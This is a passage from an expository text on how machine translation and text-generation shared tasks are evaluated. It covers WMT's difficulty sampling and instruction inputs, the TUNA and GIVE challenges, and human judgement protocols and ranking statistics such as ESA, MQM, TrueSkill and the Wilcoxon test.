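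A stored program is also useful after the campaign. Because the parsing tasks of 2017 and 2018 used TIRA, the organisers could run the old parsers on new data.

Running the programs takes the organisers time and hardware, but it lets them measure memory use and speed, which they cannot do from a file of translations. In the compression task, Gowda and colleagues asked each team for a complete package and ran them all on the same type of graphics processor, so that they could compare these measures as well as quality. One package, however, capped each translation at 150 tokens, or word pieces, which cut longer paragraphs short and lowered the system's score. The team might have noticed the missing endings if it had submitted translations instead.

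An offline machine also excludes any system that depends on a company's online model. The Amsterdam translation system sends every text to models from Google and OpenAI, so it could not run on such a platform. If many entrants rely on such models, organisers have to choose between protecting the test data and admitting the systems that people use.

### Selecting difficult documents

By 2025 translation systems were good enough that easy texts no longer separated them. If every system translates a paragraph almost perfectly, annotators who check it learn next to nothing about which system is better. Kocmi and colleagues responded with what they call difficulty sampling, which works as follows:

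1. The organisers collect many more documents than they need.
2. A program called sentinel-src-25 estimates how difficult each paragraph is to translate. It takes only the source text as input, and its developers trained it to predict the quality of translations it never receives.
3. The organisers average the estimates over all the paragraphs in a document.
4. They keep the documents with the highest average difficulty.
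5. They check these documents by hand and throw out garbled text.

Averaging difficulty over the paragraphs of a document favours documents that are difficult throughout, and may exclude the hardest paragraph in the collection. Suppose one document has three paragraphs with difficulties of 90, 20 and 20 out of 100, and another has three paragraphs at 50. The organisers keep the second because its average is higher, 50 against 43. This suits a campaign in which annotators judge paragraphs in the context of the whole document, since they would otherwise spend most of their time on easy paragraphs.

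For the speech part of the test, the organisers began with about 2,700 short video clips per language and transcribed them automatically. They discarded 90% after estimating their difficulty, which left around 270, and kept about a third of those after a manual check. The final English set had 62 clips. The manual check mattered because a program that takes only text may rate a bad transcript as difficult language. Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, and Kocmi and colleagues think transcription errors were the likely reason.

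The organisers applied the sampling procedure to news, speech and social media, but had too little material to apply it to other kinds of text. The English literary set, for example, consisted of two chapters of one story. Literary texts were the easiest to translate, perhaps because the sampling made the other sets harder, but the kinds of text differ in too many other ways for this result to prove it.

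Difficult texts are also hard for human translators. Kocmi and colleagues say that the sampling made good reference texts harder to obtain. The professional translations reached the winning cluster, the group of top entries that the evaluation cannot reliably distinguish, in only six of 15 language pairs.

### Could the selection favour some systems?

If a program chooses the test, the choice may suit some entrants better than others. How serious this is depends on how difficulty works. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, use a simple model of the score that system $m$ gets on text $x$:

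$$r_{x,m} = q_m + d_x + \varepsilon_{x,m}$$

Here $q_m$ is the system's underlying quality, $d_x$ depends only on how hard the text is, and $\varepsilon_{x,m}$ is random noise. If scores behave like this, a hard text lowers every system's expected score by the same amount. Choosing hard texts therefore doesn't change the true order of the systems, as long as annotators judge all the systems on the same texts.

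If annotators start with the hardest texts and stop early for some systems, those systems are scored only on hard texts and their averages are unfairly low. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by estimating $q$ and $d$ from the available scores, predicting the missing scores, and averaging over the full set for every system.

The main objection still holds after the correction, because the model has no term for texts that are hard for one system and easy for another. Suppose system A scores 92 on easy texts and 60 on hard ones, while system B scores 84 and 66. On a collection where 90% of the texts are easy, A wins by 88.8 to 82.2. On the hard texts alone, B wins by 66 to 60. Both rankings are correct, but someone translating ordinary news should prefer A, and a test of only hard texts would lead them to choose B.

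The problem is worse if "hard" means hard for particular systems. The estimator learned from the quality of existing translations, presumably by earlier systems, so it may select texts that expose those systems' weaknesses. The test would then put new systems of the same kind at a disadvantage to systems with different weaknesses. However, the estimator does not use the entrants' output, so the organisers could not have used it to tune the test against a rival, even by accident.

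Teams can also prepare for such a test. WMT announced in advance that it would use difficulty sampling for the news texts. Cohere, which employs the task's lead organiser, Tom Kocmi, entered a 2025 system built with "difficulty filtering", and Kocmi is the first author of the company's paper for the following year, *North Small Translate* (2026). Any advantage in 2025 was too small to bring the system near the top. Its best placing in any language pair was fifth or sixth, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 14 pairs. One system's results in one year cannot show what the ranking would have been on other texts. The organisers could test this by having annotators also judge a random sample of the documents that the procedure discards. If the systems ranked in the same order on both sets, the objection would be much weaker.

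### Instructions as part of the input

In 2026 WMT changed the input by adding instructions on how to translate each text. These could specify a formal or informal tone, supply a glossary, or require the system to preserve a format such as HTML. Kocmi (2026) wrote in the March announcement, *WMT26 General MT shared task*, that systems could ignore the instructions but that failing to follow them would count as a translation error.

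One participant asked whether an instruction could require turning a film review into a ranked list of recommendations. Kocmi replied that it could not, because the task still tested only translation. The instructions would add context, such as that hashtags should be left untranslated or errors in the source not reproduced, and annotators would see the same instructions when judging the output. Kocmi added that systems that ignored instructions could "easily compete as in the past", which is hard to reconcile with counting every failure to follow an instruction as an error. Whether they could compete depends largely on how often the instructions required something that a good translator would not have done anyway.

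Systems built on general-purpose language models could take the new input easily. Wu and colleagues added each instruction to the prompts for both the translating model and the model that compared candidate translations. Other entrants had more to do. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists one team that presented an "Instruction-Following Multilingual Translation Model" and another that built its Northern Sámi system from dictionaries and translation rules. A short script can protect hashtags and HTML tags in a rule-based system, but the rules can't handle an open-ended request for an informal tone unless the team first writes a converter, as the Madrid team did in 2011.

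The organisers changed the reference texts too. They planned to provide no references for many language pairs, and for the others to encourage translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. This saves money, but a reference that began as one system's translation will tend to resemble that system's output, so an automatic metric based on similarity may score that system higher. The risk is smaller in a campaign that ranks systems by human judgement, as WMT does.

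## Text quality and usefulness to the reader

Intrinsic evaluation assesses a generated text itself, for example by comparing it with reference texts or asking people how clear it is. Extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect, usually on how well people perform a task. For an intrinsic evaluation of the river notices, organisers could ask readers to rate each one. For an extrinsic evaluation, they could give the notices to people who live on the bank and record who moves their car in time. The results may differ because a notice can read well and still leave people unsure what to do.

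Researchers in language generation tested systems on users before the field had shared tasks. The 2014 book chapter *Comparative evaluation and shared tasks for NLG in interactive systems* mentions STOP, which wrote letters to help smokers quit. The first shared tasks added comparison between independent groups, and their organisers evaluated the same systems on both text quality and usefulness to the reader to see whether the rankings matched.

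### Describing one object among seven

The referring-expression challenges of 2007, 2008 and 2009 all used the TUNA corpus, a collection of descriptions that people typed in an online experiment. Each participant saw pictures of seven pieces of furniture or seven people and described the highlighted one (Gatt, Belz and Kow, 2009, *The TUNA-REG Challenge 2009*). The experimenters told some participants that they could mention where the picture was on the screen, and discouraged others from doing so. The corpus also records which attributes each description mentions. For "the blue fan facing left", these are the colour, the type of object and the orientation.

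The 2007 pilot covered only the choice of attributes. A system received the seven objects as lists of attributes and had to decide which ones to mention for the target. Belz and Gatt (2007), in *The Attribute Selection for GRE Challenge*, report that the organisers used 780 descriptions, a fifth of them for the test. They deliberately did not tell teams what a good description was. Instead they announced five measures:

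- uniqueness: whether the attributes fit only the target
- minimality: whether any smaller set would also have identified it
- similarity to the set that a person had chosen
- how quickly people found the object from the description
- how accurately they found it

For similarity they used the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when two sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. For a system's set $A$ and a person's set $B$,

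$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

In a scene adapted from one of Belz and Gatt's, the target is a large blue table, shown with a small red chair and a small green chair. The person in the corpus typed "the large blue table". One system chooses only the type, which gives "the table", and another chooses size and colour, which gives "the large blue one". Both descriptions fit only the table, but only the first is minimal. The first scores $2 \times 1/(1+3) = 0.5$ and the second $2 \times 2/(2+3) = 0.8$, so the second is more human-like. Yet a reader may well find the object faster from "the table", because the scene has only one table. If the person had typed "the table", the scores would have been 1 and 0, reversing the ranking. The organisers partly dealt with this in 2008 by collecting two human descriptions for each test scene.

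### Similarity against speed

Belz and Gatt recruited 30 staff at Brighton University to test how quickly and accurately readers could identify objects from the output of 15 of the 22 systems. A simple program turned each attribute set into a phrase, such as "the large grey chair facing back at the bottom". Participants read each phrase and clicked on the picture it described, for a total of 2,250 trials.

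A system from Stuttgart made the most human-like choices, with a mean Dice score of 0.77, but its descriptions were the second slowest to use, at 3.6 seconds. The fastest descriptions, at 2.5 seconds, came from a Tokyo system that ranked eighth of the 15 on human-likeness. The systems did not differ significantly in how often people clicked on the wrong picture.

Across the 15 systems, similarity and identification time had a correlation of −0.305. A negative correlation is expected, since human-like descriptions ought to be quicker to use, but this one is not statistically significant. It also depends on a second Stuttgart system, which added an arbitrary attribute to each description because of a bug and came last on both measures. Without that system, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.40, the opposite of the expected direction. Excluding both Stuttgart systems gives about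 −0.12. Fifteen systems, many of them variants of one another, were too few to distinguish a weak relationship from none.

The organisers then repeated the experiment with the corrected system. This time people read the description first and called up the pictures when they were ready, which separated reading time from identification time. Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, correlated the results with eight measures of similarity to human descriptions, including Dice and BLEU. These measures largely agreed with one another (Dice and BLEU, for example, had a correlation of 0.89). But only one of their 24 correlations with reading time, identification time and errors was significant, and it was in the wrong direction. Descriptions from systems that scored better on NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare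 word sequences, took longer to read. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one significant result is expected by chance.

Minimality was no better a guide to usefulness. Gatt and Belz (2008), in *Attribute Selection for Referring Expression Generation*, found that people took longer to identify objects when using descriptions from systems that more often produced minimal ones. They suggest that minimal descriptions often leave out the type of object, as in "the blue one", because type seldom distinguishes between objects in the TUNA scenes. However, most of this correlation comes from a single system whose descriptions were all minimal.

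The 2008 round drew 33 systems from eight teams and included a task that required systems to write the whole phrase. Gatt, Belz and Kow (2008), in *The TUNA Challenge 2008*, tested ten of these systems alongside two sets of descriptions written by people. The human descriptions took longer both to read and to act on than those from nine of the ten systems, though not all the differences were significant. This is a problem for any measure of similarity that treats human descriptions as the ideal. People had typed these descriptions online without supervision, and some may have taken little care.

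### Adding human ratings

The organisers added human judgements of quality in 2009. Eight postgraduates, all native speakers of English, saw each description with the target picture outlined in red. They used sliders to rate how easily someone else could find the picture from the description and how well the description read. Sixteen other people listened to a synthetic voice reading each description and clicked on the picture they thought was meant.

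Across the six systems that four teams entered, clarity ratings correlated at 0.95 with the share of listeners who found the right picture, and fluency ratings correlated at −0.89 with the time listeners took. None of the automatic measures correlated significantly with either listener result.

One system came second on edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn a description into the human one. Listeners using its descriptions found the right person 89% of the time, but the right piece of furniture only 46% of the time. Raters noticed the difference, scoring its clarity at 89 out of 100 for people and 30 for furniture. Edit distance did not reveal the problem, though the system's BLEU score for furniture was the lowest of the six.

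These correlations need some caution, because the clarity question asked raters to imagine somebody searching for the picture, which is almost asking them to predict the result of the other experiment. The fluency correlation is also fragile. It shrinks to about −0.37 when the two sets of human descriptions are added to the six systems, while the clarity correlation remains high, at about 0.87. Raters found the human descriptions fairly fluent, but listeners were slower with them than with any system's.

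### Guiding players through a virtual world

The GIVE challenge (Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments) put into practice the 2007 proposal to have people follow a system's instructions. *Report on the First NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Byron, Koller and colleagues, 2009) describes a treasure hunt that anyone could download. A central server randomly assigned each player one of the competing systems and one of three worlds. The system, running on its own team's computer, sent instructions as the player moved. To win, the player had to press the right buttons in order, open a safe and take a trophy, without stepping on a tile that triggered an alarm.

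Over three months the organisers collected 1,143 valid games from 48 countries. Four teams entered five systems, one of which, Warm-Cold, told players only whether they were getting closer to their next goal. The organisers included it to check that their method could detect an obviously poor system. Players also answered a questionnaire that asked for an overall rating from 1 to 7.

| System | Games won | Mean time, won games | Overall rating |
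|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 73% | 175 s | 4.6 |
| Madrid | 71% | 175 s | 4.9 |
| Austin | 40% | 129 s | 4.9 |
| Twente | 35% | 207 s | 4.3 |
| Warm-Cold | 18% | 312 s | 3.6 |

Warm-Cold had the worst ratings, but Austin and Madrid had the same score even though Madrid's players won far more often. Austin's system, which the organisers regarded as a baseline, gave one simple instruction at a time, and the players who won with it were the fastest. The times may overstate its speed, because they exclude everyone who lost or gave up.

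Unsupervised volunteers are a risky source of data. Men played 80% of the games, and the organisers could not verify the age or level of English that players reported, so they also ran a laboratory experiment. Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, in *Validating the web-based evaluation of NLG systems*, found that the two sets of results were consistent, and that the web version was cheaper and had the statistical power to detect finer differences. This is good evidence that recruiting over the internet did not distort the comparison, but it does not show that the best system in the game would also be best at guiding someone through a real building.

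In the first round players moved in fixed steps, so a system could do well with commands like "move three steps forward". In the second round they could move freely. *Report on the Second NLG Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments* (Koller, Striegnitz and colleagues, 2010) covers 1,825 games with seven systems, whose success rates ranged from 3% to 47%. This time, ranking the systems by players' overall rating gives the same order as ranking them by success, except that the bottom two change places. The differences between systems were also easier to notice, since the top three had success rates of 30% or more and the others 13% or less.

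### Why extrinsic measures became rare

Few later campaigns followed this example. In *Extrinsic versus intrinsic evaluation of natural language generation for spoken dialogue systems*, Hastie, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues found that very few studies over ten years had tested a generation component extrinsically inside a complete system, and suggested that cost might be the reason. Byron and colleagues had argued that laboratory studies were expensive and favoured larger labs.

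Running the test on the web reduced the cost per player, but the organisers still had to build a game and find people to play it. Faults in the graphics and networking code probably lost them several hundred games in the first round. Recruitment depended heavily on publicity, and the number of players rose sharply after press releases in Germany and the United States. By the third round, Garoufi (2011) was asking for players on a linguistics mailing list, in *Go on a virtual treasure hunt and help us evaluate NLG systems*. Striegnitz, Denis and colleagues (2011) had 536 games for eight systems when they wrote *Report on the Second Second Challenge on Generating Instructions in Virtual Environments*, or about 67 per system, compared with about 260 in the second round.

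Cost cannot be the whole explanation, because the first TUNA experiment needed only 30 university staff and one laptop. It was cheap because success was easy to identify, as the reader either clicked on the right picture or did not. Many generation tasks have no such clear sign of success. In the GREC tasks, which ran alongside TUNA, systems chose how to refer to the subject at each point in the introduction to a Wikipedia article. For the philosopher Jean Baudrillard, the options included his full name, "he", "who" and no word at all. Belz and Gatt's *A Repository of Data and Evaluation Resources for Natural Language Generation* lists automatic comparisons with the original text for these tasks, and human judgements of fluency, clarity and coherence. In 2008 the organisers also ran a reading and comprehension experiment, but it gave people a task that readers of such an article would not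 normally have.

Without extrinsic tests, organisers can miss large differences between systems, such as the one between Austin and Madrid. They also learn less about which readers a text works for. In the first GIVE round, players with only basic English were less likely than other players to reach the trophy with the Austin and Madrid systems, while level of English made no significant difference with the Union and Twente systems. A panel of native speakers would probably not have revealed this.

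### When ratings can stand in for use

Hastie and colleagues ask whether extrinsic evaluation adds anything to intrinsic evaluation, which is cheaper. It may add little for some texts. People who read a film description out of curiosity have no further task, so their opinion of the text is close to a measure of its usefulness. The 2009 clarity ratings support the broader claim that judges can predict whether a text will work, but those judges had all the information the listener had and were asked about the text's use.

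The close match in the second GIVE round is weaker evidence that ratings can replace the practical task, because the people rating the instructions had just tried to follow them. A judge who reads "turn left" in a list of outputs cannot tell whether it reached the player too late. Organisers who drop the practical task lose both the success rate and the experience on which players based their ratings.

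Ratings can also fail to separate systems. Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024), in *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, discuss a study on the WebNLG data in which raters could not distinguish the referring expressions of the best neural systems from those of a simple rule-based one. They suspected that the cause was the study's reliance on ratings alone, so they added two small tasks, one testing whether each expression referred to the right thing and one asking participants to suggest a better expression. With these tasks, the ratings became more reliable and separated the systems better. Such tasks do not require organisers to build an application, which makes them practical for campaigns that cannot test a text in use.

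## From human judgements to a ranking

When a campaign has no practical task to score, its organisers rank the systems by people's judgements of the texts. They must decide what each judge records and how to combine thousands of these records into one ranking. WMT has changed its methods several times since 2006, usually to fix a fault in the previous one.

### What judges see and record

At first, WMT's judges gave each translated sentence two marks out of five, one for how much of the meaning it kept and one for how well it read. They often disagreed over what a 3 meant. Relative ranking avoided this problem by dropping the marks. A judge saw a source sentence, a reference translation and the unlabelled output of five systems, and ranked the five from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking gave the organisers ten comparisons between pairs of systems.

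An ordering shows that one translation is better than another, but not by how much or whether either is good. The number of pairs of systems to compare also grows quickly, from 10 for five systems to 171 for 19. Direct Assessment, which WMT adopted as its official method in 2017, went back to marks but on a finer scale. The judge sees one translation at a time, next to the source or a reference, and moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how well the translation expresses the meaning. Each system gets its own average score, and adding a system means judging only that system's translations.

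A judge who sees one text at a time has nothing to compare it with, so the scores drift. The organisers of the E2E challenge, a 2017 task on describing restaurants from lists of attributes, used rank-based magnitude estimation (RankME) to combine scoring with comparison. A judge sees the outputs of five systems for the same input and scores each relative to a reference text whose value the organisers have fixed. If the reference is worth 100, an output twice as good gets 200 and an output half as good gets 50. The scale has no upper limit, so a judge who has already given a high score can still give a better text a higher one.

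A single score doesn't show what is wrong with a text, however, and a hurried judge can give one without reading closely. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) requires the judge, usually a professional translator, to mark every error, rate it as minor or major, and pick a category for it from a two-level list, such as "Accuracy/Mistranslation" or "Fluency/Grammar". The organisers then calculate the overall score from these errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) describes the usual scheme, which deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error. A paragraph with a mistranslated date, two awkward phrases and a misplaced comma therefore loses 7.1 points.

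MQM is slow, and judges need training to use its categories. Error Span Annotation (ESA) still has judges mark errors as minor or major, but drops the categories and the fixed weights. After marking the errors in a paragraph, the judge scores it from 0 to 100, as in Direct Assessment. Because the judge has just gone through the errors one by one, the score should be more considered than one given straight after reading.

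In 2025 WMT used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. Kocmi and colleagues had judges read only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, for the same reason that they had chosen difficult documents. Each ESA task took about an hour and contained one kind of text and output from several systems. The organisers collected two annotations of every paragraph for the ESA pairs but only one for the MQM pairs.

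### Strict and lenient judges

Some judges are stricter than others, which matters whenever they do not all score the same texts. Suppose Birch and Alder, two of the teams in the river-gauge task, write equally good notices. A lenient judge gives every notice 80 and a strict one gives every notice 50. If the lenient judge scores six of Birch's eight notices but only two of Alder's, and the strict judge scores the rest, Birch averages 72.5 and Alder 57.5, a 15-point gap caused entirely by which judge scored which notices.

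Under Direct Assessment, WMT corrected for this by standardising each judge's scores. If judge $j$ gives scores with average $\bar{x}_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$, a score $x$ from that judge becomes

$$z = \frac{x - \bar{x}_j}{s_j}$$

Standardising subtracts a judge's average from each score and divides by that judge's standard deviation. A 70 from a judge whose average is 50 and standard deviation 20 becomes 1, and so does a 90 from a judge whose average is 80 and standard deviation 10. The correction assumes that the judges received texts of roughly equal quality. If the strict judge happened to read mostly bad texts, standardising removes a real difference between the systems along with the difference between the judges. Standardised scores are also harder to interpret, since readers cannot tell from an average of 0.3 whether the translations are usable.

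In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues relied mainly on the design of the tasks to limit the effect of differences in judges' strictness. Each task mixed several systems, so a strict judge marked many of them down at once. Every judge for a language pair also completed the same control task, which researchers can use to estimate how strict each judge is. The official scores are plain averages.

### Four systems and eight notices

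Even with a single judge, averages can suggest an order that the ratings do not support. Suppose one reader rates the notices of Birch, Alder, Cedar and the organisers' template for the same eight days:

| Day | Birch | Alder | Cedar | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 85 | 83 | 60 |
| 2 | 88 | 90 | 82 | 58 |
| 3 | 75 | 83 | 74 | 55 |
| 4 | 90 | 78 | 79 | 62 |
| 5 | 60 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| 6 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 57 |
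| 7 | 94 | 89 | 86 | 61 |
| 8 | 80 | 66 | 70 | 53 |
| Average | 83.0 | 81.0 | 76.0 | 57.0 |

Birch had the highest average, followed by Alder, Cedar and the template. But Alder beat Birch on three of the days, including by 22 points on day 5. If the organisers had left out days 4 and 8, Alder would have led 84.0 to 82.3.

A significance test estimates how easily chance alone could produce a gap like this. WMT uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works as follows for Birch and Alder:

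1. Subtract Alder's rating from Birch's for each day, which gives 7, −2, −8, 12, −22, 10, 5 and 14.
2. Rank these differences by size, ignoring the signs, so that 2 has rank 1 and 22 has rank 8.
3. Add up the ranks of the differences in Alder's favour. These are 1, 4 and 8, which make 13. The ranks in Birch's favour make 23.
4. Work out how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each difference were equally likely to go either way. Here it is 55% of the time.

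Organisers usually call a difference significant if this figure, the p-value, is below 5%.

| Pair | Gap between averages | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Birch and Alder | 2 | 0.55 |
| Alder and Cedar | 5 | 0.08 |
| Birch and Cedar | 7 | 0.02 |
| Any team and the template | 19 or more | 0.008 |

The ratings support the claims that the template is worst and that Birch is better than Cedar, but they leave Alder's rank uncertain. They don't show that Alder is as good as Birch, since rating another 50 notices might well reveal a difference between the two.

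### Rank ranges and clusters

To show this uncertainty, Kocmi and colleagues give each system a range of ranks. They sort the systems by average score, then extend each system's range up and down from its own place, stopping before the first system that differs significantly from it. Birch gets 1–2, Alder 1–3, Cedar 2–3 and the template 4–4. Systems whose ranges overlap form a cluster, and no range in a cluster overlaps with one outside it. Here the three teams form the winning cluster and the template is alone in the other.

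Cedar is significantly worse than Birch but is still in the winning cluster, because Alder's range overlaps with both of theirs. In a large campaign, such chains of overlapping ranges can become very long. For English–Chinese in 2025, Algharb was first on its own with an average of 88.4. By Kocmi and colleagues' rule, the next 17 entries form a single cluster, with averages from 88.2 down to 75.7. Many systems in that cluster differ significantly from one another, so the rank ranges are more informative than the clusters.

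The size of a gap also does not reliably show whether it is significant. Algharb's 0.2-point lead over the next system counted as significant, but in English–Russian, the differences between three systems averaging 78.2, 76.2 and 75.9 did not. The Wilcoxon test depends on how consistently one system beats another across paragraphs, and a system can often win by a little but occasionally lose by a lot. Among 19 equally good systems, about nine of the 171 comparisons would come out significant by chance.

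### Rankings from wins and losses

The Wilcoxon test needs two systems' scores on the same texts, but relative ranking produces only wins and losses. The share of wins is not a fair measure either, because some systems are compared with stronger opponents than others. From 2014, WMT used TrueSkill, a method that Microsoft had developed for matching players in online games, and the E2E organisers also adopted it.

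TrueSkill represents each system's ability as a bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ for the current best guess and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the uncertainty. The probability that system A beats system B in one comparison is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + 2\beta^2}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the amount by which a system's performance varies from text to text, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by as much as the whole denominator, it is 84%. After each comparison the program raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, by more if the result was unexpected, and reduces both uncertainties. Beating a strong system therefore counts for more than beating a weak one.

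To find clusters, organisers run TrueSkill on many random samples of the judgements. They note the range of ranks that each system occupies in 95% of the runs, and separate clusters wherever the ranges do not overlap. One drawback is that the final ability is a model's estimate, and a value of 0.2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the other entrants' abilities, unlike an average of 83 out of 100.

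### How far judges agree

In 2025 Kocmi and colleagues measured agreement by correlating the scores that different judges gave on the control tasks. The correlation ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.28 for English–Japanese, each of which had about 40 judges. Judges averaged 23 seconds a paragraph for English–Ukrainian and 101 for English–Italian, but neither speed nor the number of errors marked predicted agreement.

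Almaghout and colleagues reanalysed the ESA scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Researchers conventionally require at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions, and nearly every language pair and kind of text scored below that. Egyptian Arabic exceeded 0.90, but mainly because 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, which the judges had been told to score as zero. Almaghout and colleagues add that 0.667 may be unrealistic for a task this subjective.

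Judges agree even less about where the errors are. In a set of MQM annotations from 2023, Almaghout and colleagues compared the error spans that different judges had marked in the same texts. The overlap was 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting two spans as a match if they shared at least one character. When a match also required the same error category, the score fell to 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.18 for grammar. This supports the decision to leave categories out of ESA.

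Judges also miss errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) introduces the RATE protocol and compares its results with WMT's ESA annotations of the same translations. The RATE annotators found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, while WMT's judges had found only 21% of those that the RATE annotators marked. The difference in protocol probably explains only part of this gap, since another set of ESA annotations covered 52% of the RATE errors. A longer list of errors is also not necessarily more accurate. But if the errors that judges overlook are mostly subtle, the evaluation is least reliable among the best systems, which make few obvious mistakes.

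A ranking can be useful even when judges often disagree about single paragraphs, because much of the disagreement averages out. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a system receives 400 of them, about the number in 2025, its average is uncertain by roughly one point. That is precise enough to distinguish a system at 85 from one at 75, but not to separate systems half a point apart. Averaging also does not remove a preference that all the judges share.

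### Who the judges are

Such shared preferences among raters may depend on their training. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators apply MQM to the top entries from WMT 2020, with the whole document in view. Their ranking differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine output.

WMT's judges still had varied backgrounds in 2025. Microsoft supplied professional translators and linguists for Chinese and Japanese, and translators also judged Estonian, Icelandic, Korean and Japanese–Chinese. Charles University used linguists, researchers and students. Toloka, a company that recruits annotators online, supplied bilingual speakers who had performed well on its platform. The judges' backgrounds are relevant to that year's most striking result, which was how the human translations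 ranked.

### The human reference of 2025

WMT includes its professional reference translations in the ranking as if they came from another system, without telling the judges. In 2025, the reference reached the winning cluster in six of the 15 language pairs that had one: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese. In each of the other nine, at least one system scored significantly higher than the human translator.

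The result is good evidence against treating a reference as the best possible translation, but much weaker evidence that machines translate better than people. Translators produced the reference on an ordinary commission, and Kocmi and colleagues point out that it did not go through the revision that a published or legally certified translation does. It was also compared with the best of about 18 systems for each pair, although it had not itself been chosen as the best of many human translations. Because ESA directs attention to errors, a correct but flat translation can score as well as one that captures the author's voice.

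Some of the nine defeats were also very narrow. In English–Maasai, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 9.8 out of 100 and the human reference 9.6. The difference was statistically significant, so the human translation missed the winning cluster, but agreement between the judges was only 0.17, and they rated both translations almost unusable. For Czech–German and English–Czech, Kocmi and colleagues list only one judge each, so each of those defeats rests on one person's opinion.

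Grouping the 15 pairs by who judged them gives a suggestive pattern:

| Judges | Language pairs with a human reference | Reference in the winning cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators (Estonian, Icelandic, Korean, Japanese–Chinese) | 4 | 4 |
| Microsoft's translators and linguists (Chinese, Japanese) | 2 | 1 |
| Charles University (Czech–Ukrainian, Czech–German, English–Czech) | 3 | 0 |
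| Toloka's online annotators (six pairs) | 6 | 1 |

The only success among Toloka's pairs was Egyptian Arabic, where most of the machine output was in the wrong variety. The pattern fits Freitag and colleagues' finding that professionals value human translation more highly. But the groups judged different languages, and machine translation may be weaker in Estonian and Icelandic than in Russian or German.

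A later experiment also counts against expertise as a simple explanation. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated nine systems and the human reference on 97 paragraphs from the 2025 English–Japanese test. The reference had won this pair by 3.4 points in WMT's official results, in a cluster of its own. In the experiment, it came fifth of ten when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four together. The experiment left out the literary texts and used different judges, so it is hard to say which change mattered, or whether human evaluations give repeatable results at all.

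### Several translations on one screen

The experiment tested the protocol behind WMT's 2026 evaluation. In contrastive ESA, the judge reads a source document beside several translations of it, marks minor and major errors in each, and scores each paragraph. Finding a mistake in one translation makes it easier to spot the same mistake in the next, and the judge reads the source only once. Contrastive ESA returns to the side-by-side view of relative ranking and RankME, but still gives each system an average on a fixed scale.

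Zouhar and colleagues also changed the scale. Scores now go up in steps of 5, and each band has a description. A score between 45 and 60, for example, means that the main ideas come across but the text is usable only after substantial revision. They tested this change separately by having judges use the old and new versions with one translation on screen. With the new version, two judges' scores for the same text differed by 13.4 points on average, compared with 15.9 with the old one. Judges also marked more errors with the new version, 3.5 per paragraph instead of 2.8, but took about 11% longer.

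A larger trial then varied the number of translations on screen:

| Translations on screen | Seconds per paragraph | Average difference between two judges | Ranking stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 0.797 |

Stability is how closely a ranking from part of the data matches the ranking from all of it, with 1 for an exact match. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing judges three translations at once, which took 31% less time than showing one. The reduction in time is clear, and nearly all of it comes from going from one translation to two. The improvement in quality is less certain, because the differences in stability are small. Judges who rated the same text twice were also slightly less consistent with three translations on screen than with one.

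Seeing translations together can bias the scores too. Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores that the same translation received when shown beside different translations, and found that a better one beside it lowered its score by about half a point on average. The position on the screen made very little difference. They consider the bias harmless if the program chooses at random which translations appear together, since every system's translations are then shown beside strong and weak ones equally often.

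### More judgements for the best systems

In 2025 WMT could not afford to have people judge every entry, so it used automatic metrics to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human evaluation. This left 25 English–Japanese systems without human judgements. For 2026 WMT planned to have people judge every team's primary system, except obviously broken ones. It would use dynamic sampling, in which weak systems are judged less often instead of being excluded beforehand.

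In their work on allocating evaluation effort, Zouhar and colleagues analysed a version that begins with a warm-up, in which judges rate every system on the same few texts. The program then ranks the systems provisionally and chooses which one to evaluate next, with probability inversely proportional to its rank. It updates the ranking as scores arrive. With four systems, the leader would get about 48 of the next 100 ratings, the second 24, the third 16 and the last 12. With 15 systems, the leader would get about 30% and the last 2%.

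These proportions follow from how much the organisers care about mistakes at each rank. Zouhar and colleagues prove that if an error at rank $r$ matters in proportion to $1/r^2$, the best allocation is proportional to the square root of that weight, $1/r$. The proof assumes that every system's scores vary by the same amount, which is not true of real scores. If the organisers care equally about all ranks, the best allocation is the traditional equal one.

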